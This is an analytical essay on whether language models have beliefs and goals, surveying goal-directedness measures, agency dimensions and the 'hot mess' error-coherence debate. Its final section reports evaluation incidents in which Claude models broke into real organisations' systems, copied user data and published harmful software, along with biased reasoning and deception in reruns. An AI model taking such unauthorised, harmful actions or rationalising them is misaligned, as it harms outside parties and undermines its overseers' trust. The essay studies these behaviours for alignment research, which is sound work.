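The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further. In a passage quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), they describe ChatGPT as "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans. They argue that people make sense of a chatbot by ascribing to it a whole set of attitudes and abilities at once. If they are right, ChatGPT has desires, and we can ask whether those agree with ours.

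Cappelen and Dever also point out that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, soon stops seeming to understand, while modern chatbots continue to seem as if they do. Freire and colleagues raise two objections. A language model's accuracy can decline during a long conversation, and even a consistent model might only be producing a more convincing illusion of understanding. The first objection will matter less as models improve. The second is stronger, but an interpretationist can reply that we can test whether the chatbot's supposed beliefs and desires predict what it does next, instead of relying on the impression it gives.

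One can also ascribe mental states to language models without ascribing goals to them. Dung and Thormann (2026) call anyone who explains the models' abilities by mental states an "inflationist". Inflationists include people who think models have mental representations and people who think some models are conscious. Someone who thinks models have mental representations could still call a model neither aligned nor misaligned.

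In 2022 Shanahan urged caution about all such language, and he distinguished the bare model from the chatbot built around it. He argued that the model may "know" that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words, but that it would be a category mistake to confuse this with knowing where Burundi is. The model may also "know" that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but *twinkle twinkle little* is not a fact that anyone could know. He thought it made sense to ask whether the whole chatbot has beliefs, but he concluded that a simple question-answering system does not, because it can't check its words against the world.

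In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he never meant to rule out beliefs in machines, and was asking when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". The word applies most naturally to someone who goes to see whether a pot is full of water, looks inside and reports back. A chatbot limited to text can't do that. As developers add images, web access, the ability to run programs or a robot body, he thinks the word needs fewer qualifications. Many chatbots can now look at a photograph of the pot, so his 2022 warning applies less strongly to them.

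Shanahan has also suggested ways of talking about chatbots that don't treat them as people. In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe apparent deception and self-awareness as roles a chatbot plays. A later paper of his, *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), calls current models "surely more than 'stochastic parrots'" but finds little reason to believe their statements about their own consciousness. ChainCatcher (2026) reported that he gave a lecture in May 2026 on how closely these "strange mind-like entities" resemble minds.

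Shanahan's argument about belief suggests a similar one about goals. We have many more chances to see whether a chatbot would get around obstacles, as the improved thermostat did, if it can search, write programs and correct its own mistakes than if it gives one answer and stops.

### Testing for beliefs

Smolin and Wilder based an experiment on the interpretationists' idea. They asked whether a single number, understood as a model's degree of belief in something, could predict the model's answers to many different questions about it.

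They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to find out who is secretly a werewolf, and considered whether a particular player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

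Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked about likelihood, and one asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve put the same choice in three ways at each of four levels of caution. The table shows one level for a patient.

| Form of the question | What the model reads | When it should say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the chance of disease is at least 20 percent | At 20 percent or more |
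| Costs | Missing a case is 4 times as costly as a needless screening | Above 20 percent |
| Bet | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not | Above 20 percent |

The bet shows where the 20 percent comes from. If the chance of disease is *p*, the expected gain is

4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1,

which is positive when *p* is more than 0.2. With a prize of *r* points, the switching point is 1/(*r* + 1). Smolin and Wilder used prizes of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points, which give switching points of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 percent.

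They assumed that a model has a degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1, and that its probability *P* of saying yes to a decision follows the rule

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* + *β* log(*z* / (1 − *z*)), with *β* greater than 0.

Together, *α* and *β* fix the belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and *β* also fixes how sharply it switches from no to yes as its belief rises. If the switch comes at a belief of 20 percent and *β* is 3, the model says yes about 95 percent of the time when its belief is 40 percent, and about 8 percent of the time when its belief is 10 percent. The rule has to be this simple for the test to mean anything, because with a flexible enough rule one number could encode any behavior, much as Dennett could invent desires to fit his lectern.

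Smolin and Wilder estimated the rule from some of the cases and tested it on others. In the new cases, they inferred the belief from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred the belief from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. One measure of success was how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, and perfect prediction would score 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the inferred belief explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

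For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate for question forms and subject areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when estimating the rule. Asking such a model once for a probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all its other answers combined. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form, but this inconsistency largely disappeared in the strongest models.

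A further experiment tested whether a model's beliefs stay the same across conversations. Two models each reasoned about the same patient's case five separate times, and gave five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in their answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A model can therefore have different beliefs about the same patient in different conversations. If goals vary in the same way, a model might be misaligned in one conversation and not in another.

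### From beliefs to goals

For interpretationists, this is good evidence that describing capable models as having beliefs is useful. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that these are beliefs. Fenoglio presumably would, since the models made no commitments. But he could not easily call the word "belief" useless, because attributing beliefs to the models helped predict decisions in areas that the estimates had not covered.

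Beliefs also matter for some accusations of misalignment. If a chatbot's bets implied that a player was probably the werewolf while it told everyone she was innocent, an observer would have some reason to suspect a lie rather than a mistake, though the bets would not show why it lied.

The study shows much less about goals, because twelve of the thirteen decisions came with a goal or a rule. When the penalty for missing a case rises, a model that follows its instructions will screen patients at a lower probability. This looks like the test Kenton and colleagues proposed, in which an agent changes its behavior when its actions have different effects. But here the effects exist only in the wording of the question, since nobody awards any points. A spreadsheet with the right formula would also switch at 20 percent. A model that passes this test can act on a belief and a given goal, but it may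 have no goal when nobody supplies one.

The plain decision is more informative, because the model itself has to judge how bad each kind of error is. If it starts recommending screening at 10 percent, then by the formula for the bet, it acts as though missing a case were nine times as bad as a needless screening. A hospital that considered a missed case only four times as bad would disagree with that weighting, and might call the model misaligned with hospital policy.

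That would be fair on a behavioral definition, but on a motivational one the hospital would need to know whether the model was trying to catch the disease or had only learned a cutoff from medical guidelines. To check, the hospital could tell the model that the screening test was unavailable and see whether it looked for another way to diagnose the disease. Measures of goal-directedness use tasks with several steps, in which a system can respond to such setbacks. Smolin and Wilder asked only for single decisions, so their models never had to try a second time.

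## Language models stacking blocks: agency and alignment by degree

A single decision shows little about how hard a model would work towards a goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) gave eight models longer tasks that involved measuring blocks and building towers. They scored how much of its ability each model used towards the goal, rather than classifying it as goal-directed or not. If agency comes in degrees, alignment verdicts that depend on agency may have to come in degrees too.

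### How much of its ability a model uses

The blocks existed only in text, and each was between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. A model could ask for a block's height any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10 percent, as stated in the instructions. For a 9 cm block, one reading is typically off by about 0.9 cm, and the average of nine readings by only 0.3 cm. A model trying to build the tallest tower therefore had a good reason to measure more than once.

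| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower it could from two of them |
| Cognitive effort | Read the heights and divide all the blocks into two towers, making the shorter one as tall as possible |
| Plan and execute | Plan the two towers and build them, although a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and scraps of Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it |
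| Combined | Measure, plan and build |

A poor tower doesn't prove that a model wasn't trying, because it may just be bad at measuring. Everitt and colleagues therefore tested each skill separately, for example by asking for the height of a single block. From these results they simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it used its skills fully. The score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result).

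Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model's measuring skills would let it average 17 cm, but it averages only 16. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A less skilled model that could average only 16 cm, and does, scores 1. It scores higher, even though its towers are no taller on average, because it makes full use of its measuring skills.

Most models fell short of 1, especially when they had to measure. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead with a poor tower anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They did very well at planning and building, and their scores on the measuring tasks were too close to 1 for the researchers to be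 sure they fell short. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers that someone else had specified, but no better than other models when they also had to plan, which lowered their scores.

Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better at information gathering when its instructions urged it to "really go for it", and worse when they said its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did not use its full ability. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, so the length of the conversations does not fully explain the shortfall.

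The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about them. The models date from early 2025, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing brevity rather than pursuing no goal.

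In a newer experiment, reported in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the language model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, though nobody had asked it to. Three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. The researchers also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, and found that its moves broadly fitted this map. Such maps could help distinguish a model that no longer represents its position correctly from one that has stopped pursuing the goal.

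### How well a goal predicts behavior

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The paper measures goal-directedness by how much ascribing a goal improves prediction over random guessing.

Suppose that a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. Someone guessing at random gives each direction a probability of 0.5. Someone who supposes that the mouse wants cheese but makes mistakes can give 0.8 to the direction of the cheese. The measure averages the logarithms of the probabilities that each person gave to what the mouse really did, and subtracts one average from the other:

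(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. To allow for imperfect agents, MacDermott and colleagues consider each level of success a system could have in pursuing the goal. For each level, they take the most random behavior that would achieve it, and they use whichever of these behaviors best predicts what the system does.

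The two measures can give different scores to a mouse that always goes to the side where it smells cheese, but smells it on the wrong side a fifth of the time. The mouse scores 1 on Everitt and colleagues' formula because it makes full use of its unreliable sense of smell. It scores 0.19, or 28 percent of the maximum, on MacDermott and colleagues' measure if the observer knows where the cheese is but not what the mouse smelled.

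An ordinary thermostat would score higher than this mouse on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. If it always heats the room when the room is cold and never otherwise, the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees predicts its behavior perfectly, while random guessing is right half the time. Orseau and colleagues proposed a comparison with a simple switching rule instead of random guesses, and the goal predicts the thermostat's behavior no better than that rule. A high score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure is therefore weak evidence that a system is an agent in the stricter sense.

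A low score is also weak evidence that a system has no goals, because the researcher chooses which outcomes to measure. A researcher who measures only whether a mouse gets cheese will miss that it is looking for warmth. A high score can mislead too. If the outcomes include the system's own actions, any predictable system can appear to have the goal of doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text in this way would not be very informative.

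A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese explains its movements just as well. This matters for alignment because a system that scores high with respect to some target may reliably work against it.

### Five dimensions of agency

Both measures put systems on a single scale. Dung (2025) argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that agency has five dimensions and that a system can be high on one and low on another.

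- **Goal-directedness:** it seeks out certain states and maintains them when something disturbs them.
- **Autonomy:** it acts without someone prompting it and, at higher levels, relies on what it has learned.
- **Efficacy:** it affects the world without someone else carrying out its actions.
- **Planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
- **Intentionality:** it acts for reasons and can reflect on them.

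Dung says that one system has more agency than another only if it is at least equal on every dimension of agency and higher on at least one. Many pairs of systems therefore can't be ranked overall. For example, a bacterium starts moving by itself but can't plan, while a chess program can plan but doesn't begin a game until somebody starts one. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) also treats agency as having several dimensions, and *Agency from a causal perspective* lists eight and describes GPS navigation as "somewhat goal-directed".

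Under a motivational definition, an alignment verdict should depend on only one of Dung's dimensions, goal-directedness. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move little except their eyes, have low efficacy in Dung's sense, but their wishes can agree or conflict with other people's as much as anyone's. Likewise, taking away an AI system's internet access reduces the damage it can do without bringing its goals closer to ours. Dung makes goal-directedness a condition for the other dimensions. A robot that chose all its movements at random might act without help, but he would not call it an agent.

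He also distinguishes a minimal level of goal-directedness from a higher one, in which a system represents how good various outcomes are and chooses the action it expects to lead to the best one. A system with only learned habits repeats actions that were rewarded in the past. Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions in animals by making a reward worthless and watching whether the animal keeps working for it. GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to the useless key looks a little like a habit, although the model planned well when the key did open a door.

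### Consistent and random errors

If a system pursues the wrong goal, we might expect it to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail like this or fail at random, in ways that serve no goal. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as a tendency to choose the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that comes from giving different answers on different runs. Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of total error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the total is. It is 0 if all the error is consistent and 1 if all of it is random.

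They tested large models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, software problems checked automatically by running tests, and questions about AI safety. They also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function.

The clearest finding was that the share of error that was random increased as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might only mean that hard questions require more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had more random error but were right about as often. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked a question about being disconnected.

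The results for larger models were mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and a smaller share of those errors was random. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. Among the small models that imitated the search for a lowest point, bias fell faster than variance as size increased, meaning that the models learned which point to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

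Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal that nobody trained it to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about goals that developers reward by mistake, because training would make a model pursue those goals more consistently.

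### Can a system that fails at random be misaligned?

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a problem with the measure itself. When each answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the random share comes to roughly

(share of answers that differ from the model's most common answer) / (share of answers that are wrong).

If a model is right eight times out of nine, both shares are 1/9 and it scores 1, the maximum. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the right answer once, it scores (1/9) / (8/9) = 0.125. The score therefore makes a model that is nearly always right look far more "incoherent" than one that is nearly always wrong. As models improve, their most common answer is right more often, which pushes the score up even if their answers vary less. Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to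 the same kind of data, including how often two answers to a question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three model families.

This undermines the evidence about model size more than the evidence about longer reasoning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a forum post, offers a different explanation for the reasoning evidence. A short argument may support only one or two possible answers, while a long one could make almost any of them look plausible. The extra variation would then come from the questions, and comparing long and short attempts at the same question would not rule this out.

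Another forum contributor, RobertM, objected in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* to drawing any comfort from the random share of errors, because a model could make hardly any errors, nearly all of them random, and still pursue goals that conflict with ours. In the comments on the post, the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some of the implications. But they maintained that a model with mostly random errors would be better than one with mostly consistent errors, because its bad behavior would be less likely to add up over time or across copies.

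That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because whether errors look random depends on what an observer records. Suppose an agent has to cut a company's computing bill, and in ten runs it breaks ten different rules to do so. An auditor who records which rule the agent broke will see almost pure variance. One who records only whether it broke a rule will see the same failure ten times, and will have much more reason to suspect that the agent doesn't care about rules. Hägele and colleagues say that bias exists only relative to a target, so they chose tasks with clear targets. They acknowledge that this choice limits what they can measure about hidden goals.

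We also cannot tell from the share of random error whether a system is aligned, misaligned or neither. An agent that tries to do what its operator wants but often makes mistakes is aligned by Christiano's definition, like the assistant who bought the wrong fruit. A system that pursues no goal for more than a few steps may be neither aligned nor misaligned. Yet Sohl-Dickstein (2023), whose blog post introduced the hot mess idea, counted acting without any consistent goal as a second way for an AI to be misaligned, which fits a behavioral definition.

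The proportion of bad answers has a similar weakness as a measure of misalignment. If 30 percent of a model's answers express hostile goals, the model may have a stable hostile goal that it sometimes hides, or it may adopt a different character each time. Calling it "30 percent misaligned" doesn't distinguish these cases. Graham and colleagues tested the consistency of various models by asking them 175 questions, 20 times each. They chose clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously better answer, which made contradictions less likely to result from misunderstanding or indifference. Leading models took an average of about 1.06 incompatible positions per question, while a version of GPT-4.1 trained on other researchers' examples of insecure code took about 2.4. When asked who it was, this version gave five incompatible identities. When asked about unintended goals, it once claimed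 to want as much power as possible and another time to break rules for the good of the world.

### A threshold, a fading verdict or two scores

A safety team that accepts degrees of agency could still set a threshold and might decide that a system can be aligned or misaligned only if its goal-directedness is at least 0.5. Laws set thresholds for voting and driving because officials need a rule they can apply. But if two systems had the same unwanted goal and scored 0.49 and 0.51, the first would be neither aligned nor misaligned and the second would be misaligned, although engineers should expect almost the same behavior from both. The choice of measure could matter more than the threshold. For example, the mouse with the poor nose scores 1 on one measure and 28 percent of the maximum on the other.

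The team could instead let the verdict fade as agency fades. A simple formula would be

misalignment = goal-directedness × distance from the target,

with both quantities between 0 and 1. Consider an agent that plans for days to cut a computing bill, and whose goal is nearly right except that it cares slightly too little about customers' privacy. Compare it with a muddled companion chatbot that has a faint tendency to keep lonely users from calling their friends.

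Bill-cutting agent: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

Companion chatbot: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

The formula gives the agent and the chatbot the same score, but they need different precautions. If engineers close one route to the customers' data, the agent may look for another, whereas the chatbot will probably lose track of what it was doing within a few messages. If a new round of training made both fully goal-directed without changing their aims, the agent's score would rise to 0.1 and the chatbot's to 0.9.

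The formula also can't express the "neither" verdict. A fully goal-directed agent with exactly the right goal scores 1 × 0 = 0. A stone has no goal, so there is no distance to multiply. But its goal-directedness is 0, so any number used for the distance gives a score of 0, and the stone counts as being as well aligned as the agent.

"Slightly misaligned" can mean either a weak pursuit of a terrible goal or a determined pursuit of a nearly right one. Courts make a similar distinction between how responsible people are and what they intended. A court may hold a ten-year-old who sets fire to a barn less responsible than an adult without concluding that the child meant to do less damage.

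Keeping two scores avoids these problems. The agent gets 0.9 for goal-directedness and 0.1 for distance, the chatbot gets 0.1 and 0.9, and the stone gets 0 and a blank. *Just Do It!?* (2025) similarly describes tests of computer-operating agents in which an AI judge scored whether an agent showed an intention to pursue its task blindly and, separately, whether it fully carried out that intention. A single score could not have distinguished an agent that tried to do something harmful and failed from one that never tried.

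A company can't tell from two scores alone which system is worse, because that depends on how it will use the systems. The scores are also not equally easy to estimate. If a mouse goes towards the cheese 55 percent of the time, its score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness is only 0.005, and in a few dozen trials it could easily appear to be avoiding the cheese. As goal-directedness falls, it becomes harder to say what the goal is, and at some point the score for distance should be left blank. Using two scores is still the better choice, but it leaves open where that point is.

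### Heaps and borderline agents

The ancient paradox of the heap shows why it is hard to find the point at which a system becomes an agent. Ten thousand grains of sand can make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap. But if we repeat that step 9,999 times, we have to call a single grain a heap. The same reasoning applies to the improved thermostat that found ten ways to warm a room. If it is an agent, and removing one small ability never turns an agent into a non-agent, then the ordinary thermostat on the wall is an agent too.

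In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine developed an answer called supervaluation. The word "heap" has no exact boundary, but there are many acceptable places to draw one. A sentence is true if it is true for every acceptable boundary, false if it is false for every one, and neither if the result depends on which we choose. Richmond Thomason used the same principle to fill the gaps left by category mistakes.

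Wherever we draw the boundary, there is one grain whose removal crosses it, so "removing one grain never makes a difference" is false and the paradox fails. Critics dislike the consequence that "some exact number of grains is the smallest heap" is true even though no particular number is the right one.

Suppose that any boundary for "agent" between 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale of goal-directedness is acceptable. The table gives the verdicts on three systems that each tend towards something in conflict with the target. The verdicts are based on a motivational definition and Russell's approach, on which "it is aligned" is false of a system without goals.

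| Verdict | System at 0.9 | System at 0.5 | System at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is aligned | false | false | false |
| It is misaligned | true | no clear answer | false |
| It is neither | false | no clear answer | true |
| It is misaligned or neither | true | true | true |

The system at 0.5 is a borderline case. It is misaligned if we draw the boundary for agency at 0.4, and neither aligned nor misaligned if we draw it at 0.6. It isn't aligned either way, so a company could not justify treating it as aligned on the grounds that philosophers haven't decided whether it is an agent.

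"No clear answer yet" can also mean that nobody has enough evidence. When the improved thermostat found its ten routes, the owner could learn more by checking whether a programmer had listed them in advance. In a borderline case, the owner might know everything about how the system works and still have to decide how to use the word "agent". Timothy Williamson disagrees, because he thinks vague words have exact boundaries that we can't know, but even on his view further tests of the system would not settle the matter.

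The "neither" verdict on a search engine that applies a fixed formula differs from both, because it doesn't depend on further evidence and no acceptable boundary for "agent" would include the engine. Only a change to the engine itself could make it the kind of thing that is aligned or misaligned. Dung accepts that there are borderline agents but thinks a useful account of agency should give a definite answer for most things. On his account, a pocket calculator is definitely not an agent.

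These differences affect what a developer should do next. A developer who lacks evidence should run more tests. One with a borderline system should prepare for the possibility that it will work around obstacles, whatever the system is called. Another round of training might take that system from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing what it tends towards, and it would then be misaligned by any acceptable standard.

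## AI agents that attacked real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, AI companies had to judge their agents from the records of attacks that nobody had planned. Researchers who ask a language model to stack blocks, by contrast, choose the goal in advance and can work out how well the model could have done. Anthropic first blamed a set of these attacks mainly on the way it had run its tests. Six weeks later it called them misalignment, because it had changed its mind about whether the models' beliefs excused them, not because it had discovered a hidden goal.

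### The first verdict

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. The company found them by searching 141,006 records of cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag game, in which a model has to break into a fictional target's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave it access, and nobody had told it which systems were off limits.

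- **Claude Opus 4.7** mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had almost the same name, and copied data about the company's users.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it.
- **An unreleased research model** broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after recognizing that the company was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, though it saw no perfectly sharp line between the two. The test setup had malfunctioned, and the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they reached were simulated. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

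This reasoning fits a definition of alignment based on motives. Under that definition, a model that attacks a real company while trying to win a game is aligned if it mistakes the company for part of the game and is trying to do only what its operator wants. Christiano's assistant who bought the wrong fruit is aligned for the same reason.

Opus 4.7 was already a difficult case in July, because its written reasoning recognized that the target was real. Anthropic explained that the model had assumed the real company was part of the challenge. That belief was still false, but it was about whether the model had permission to attack the company, not whether the company was real. Anthropic also thought Mythos 5 had gone further than it should have, regardless of what it believed.

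### The second verdict

On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described the incidents as both an operational security failure and two alignment issues. On September 9, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) completed the reclassification and named two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

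Anthropic now said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. It added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. But Anthropic still found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to escape oversight, so it kept that half of its July defense and dropped only the half about Claude's beliefs.

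### Showing the evidence to fresh copies

Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5, so it checked whether the model could have told that the systems were real. It showed the results of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the record. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be likely signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model clearly labeled new evidence as real after only 1 percent of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation 72 percent of the time, and otherwise ignored the question.

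The gap doesn't prove bias by itself, because the original model had an instruction saying that there was no internet access, and a reasonable reader would give that some weight. Suppose the instruction makes a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each new piece of evidence is three times as likely to turn up on the real internet. After one piece, the odds are still about 333 to 1 for a simulation, so the reader should go on calling it one. After seven independent pieces, the odds for the real internet are

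3⁷ / 1,000 = 2,187 / 1,000 ≈ 2.2 to 1.

The pieces of evidence in such a case are not really independent, because a good simulation would look real in many ways at once. Anthropic pointed out in July that these tests often include realistic details. So the reader's doubts should not shrink as the evidence accumulates.

Mythos 5's doubts did shrink, at least in what it told people. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around the time it settled on its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in as many as 88 percent of its answers. This had fallen to 15 percent by about the 250th of some 1,880 actions, and was near zero when the model published the software. It rose to around 30 percent late in the run, after the model's record of its own work was condensed for a second time.

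The model acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, and 13 percent of the time otherwise. This framing should have been irrelevant, because the evidence about the systems was the same in both cases. Anthropic did not consider the effect large.

### Editing the record

Anthropic changed the text the models saw and reran them from chosen points in the records to find out which beliefs affected the models' actions.

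| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | It wrote that they might be real in 88 percent of reruns instead of 11, but left the test environment about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was real | It never published the software by the original route, though in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
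| Opus 4.7 | Signs that the target was an established business | It acted against the target in 67 percent of reruns instead of 69 |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It acted against the target in 23 percent of reruns, and nearly always only read data |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the systems were real | It stopped in every rerun, compared with 5.5 percent when nothing was changed |

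Opus 4.7's belief about permission was the one that mattered. It readily accepted that the company was real, and more proof of this made no difference. When asked whether it was authorized, it said yes 75 percent of the time, but when asked who had authorized it and whether that covered a real company's systems, it always conceded that it had no authorization.

The charge of recklessness rests mainly on the results for Mythos 5. If it had attacked only because of a mistaken belief, evidence against that belief should have made it attack less. The evidence changed what it wrote, but its actions stayed much the same until somebody removed all doubt.

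Evidence since July makes the research model look better in some ways and worse in others. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and it later described its own reasoning as biased. Anthropic had cited its decision to stop as a hopeful sign, but when the company replayed that part of the record, the model rarely stopped. It was much more likely to stop earlier on if someone offered it a way out. When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task every time within four turns of losing its original target.

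### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. One tool describes activations in ordinary language. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation for 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these the tool produced a description suggesting that the system was real.

This might mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tool's descriptions can contain made-up details, and some of the accurate ones may not be evidence of hidden doubts. When the tool described the model as building a justification for continuing, the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the description may only have been a summary of the text. Anthropic considered the results inconclusive by themselves. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and better tools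 would not settle this.

### How often it happens again

A few runs are weak evidence of how a model usually behaves, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person, in 82 percent of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent of runs, respectively.

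Anthropic warned against reading too much into these rates, because an automated tester was actively trying to bring out bad behavior and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. The models also did harm only when they had written that the situation was in some way fake, and this time they were right. A model that does harm only in simulations it has correctly identified might be safe, but the original incidents showed that a model may not be able to identify them correctly.

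The rates are therefore better evidence of a difference between models than of how dangerous any of them is, and even the difference depends partly on how the tester worked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers further missteps by Claude models that the company ranked as significantly less severe, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.

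### Careless or deceived?

July's verdict assumes that the models sincerely believed they were in a simulation and would have held back if they had known better. September's assumes either that the task distorted their beliefs or that possible harm to outsiders counted for too little in what they did. A simple model shows how hard it is to choose between these accounts. Suppose that an agent goes ahead whenever

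*p* × *h* < 1,

where *p* is the probability it gives to the systems being real, and *h* is how bad it considers an attack on a real system, measured against the value of finishing the task.

A careless agent with *h* = 1.05 would behave as Mythos 5 did. If the evidence raised its *p* from 0.1 to 0.9, it would still go ahead, because 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945. It would stop only when a plain statement raised *p* to 0.99, which gives 1.04.

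A careful agent might have *h* = 10, so that it goes ahead only if *p* is below 0.1. It would behave in the same way if the ambiguous evidence left its *p* at 0.05, because *hp* would be 0.5 with that evidence and 9.9 with the plain statement. Such an agent could truthfully write that the systems *might* be real. At one point Mythos 5 put the chance that they were real at 5 percent, and it lowered this to 1 or 2 percent when asked why it was going ahead.

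The two agents need different training. The careful one needs to get better at judging evidence. That would not be enough for the careless one, which would be dangerous even if its judgments were perfect. A third agent might have a low *p* only because it was determined to finish the task. Anthropic's term "biased reasoning" fits that agent best, and the falling rate of acknowledged harm is some evidence of such reasoning.

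*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) had already described this sort of problem. A deception detector needs examples that people have correctly labeled as honest or deceptive. To label an example as strategic deception, they have to say what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve. The three researchers, at Google DeepMind, consider such claims about current language models difficult at best and "possibly underdetermined" at worst. If they are underdetermined, several combinations of beliefs and goals fit everything the model does, as with the careless and careful agents.

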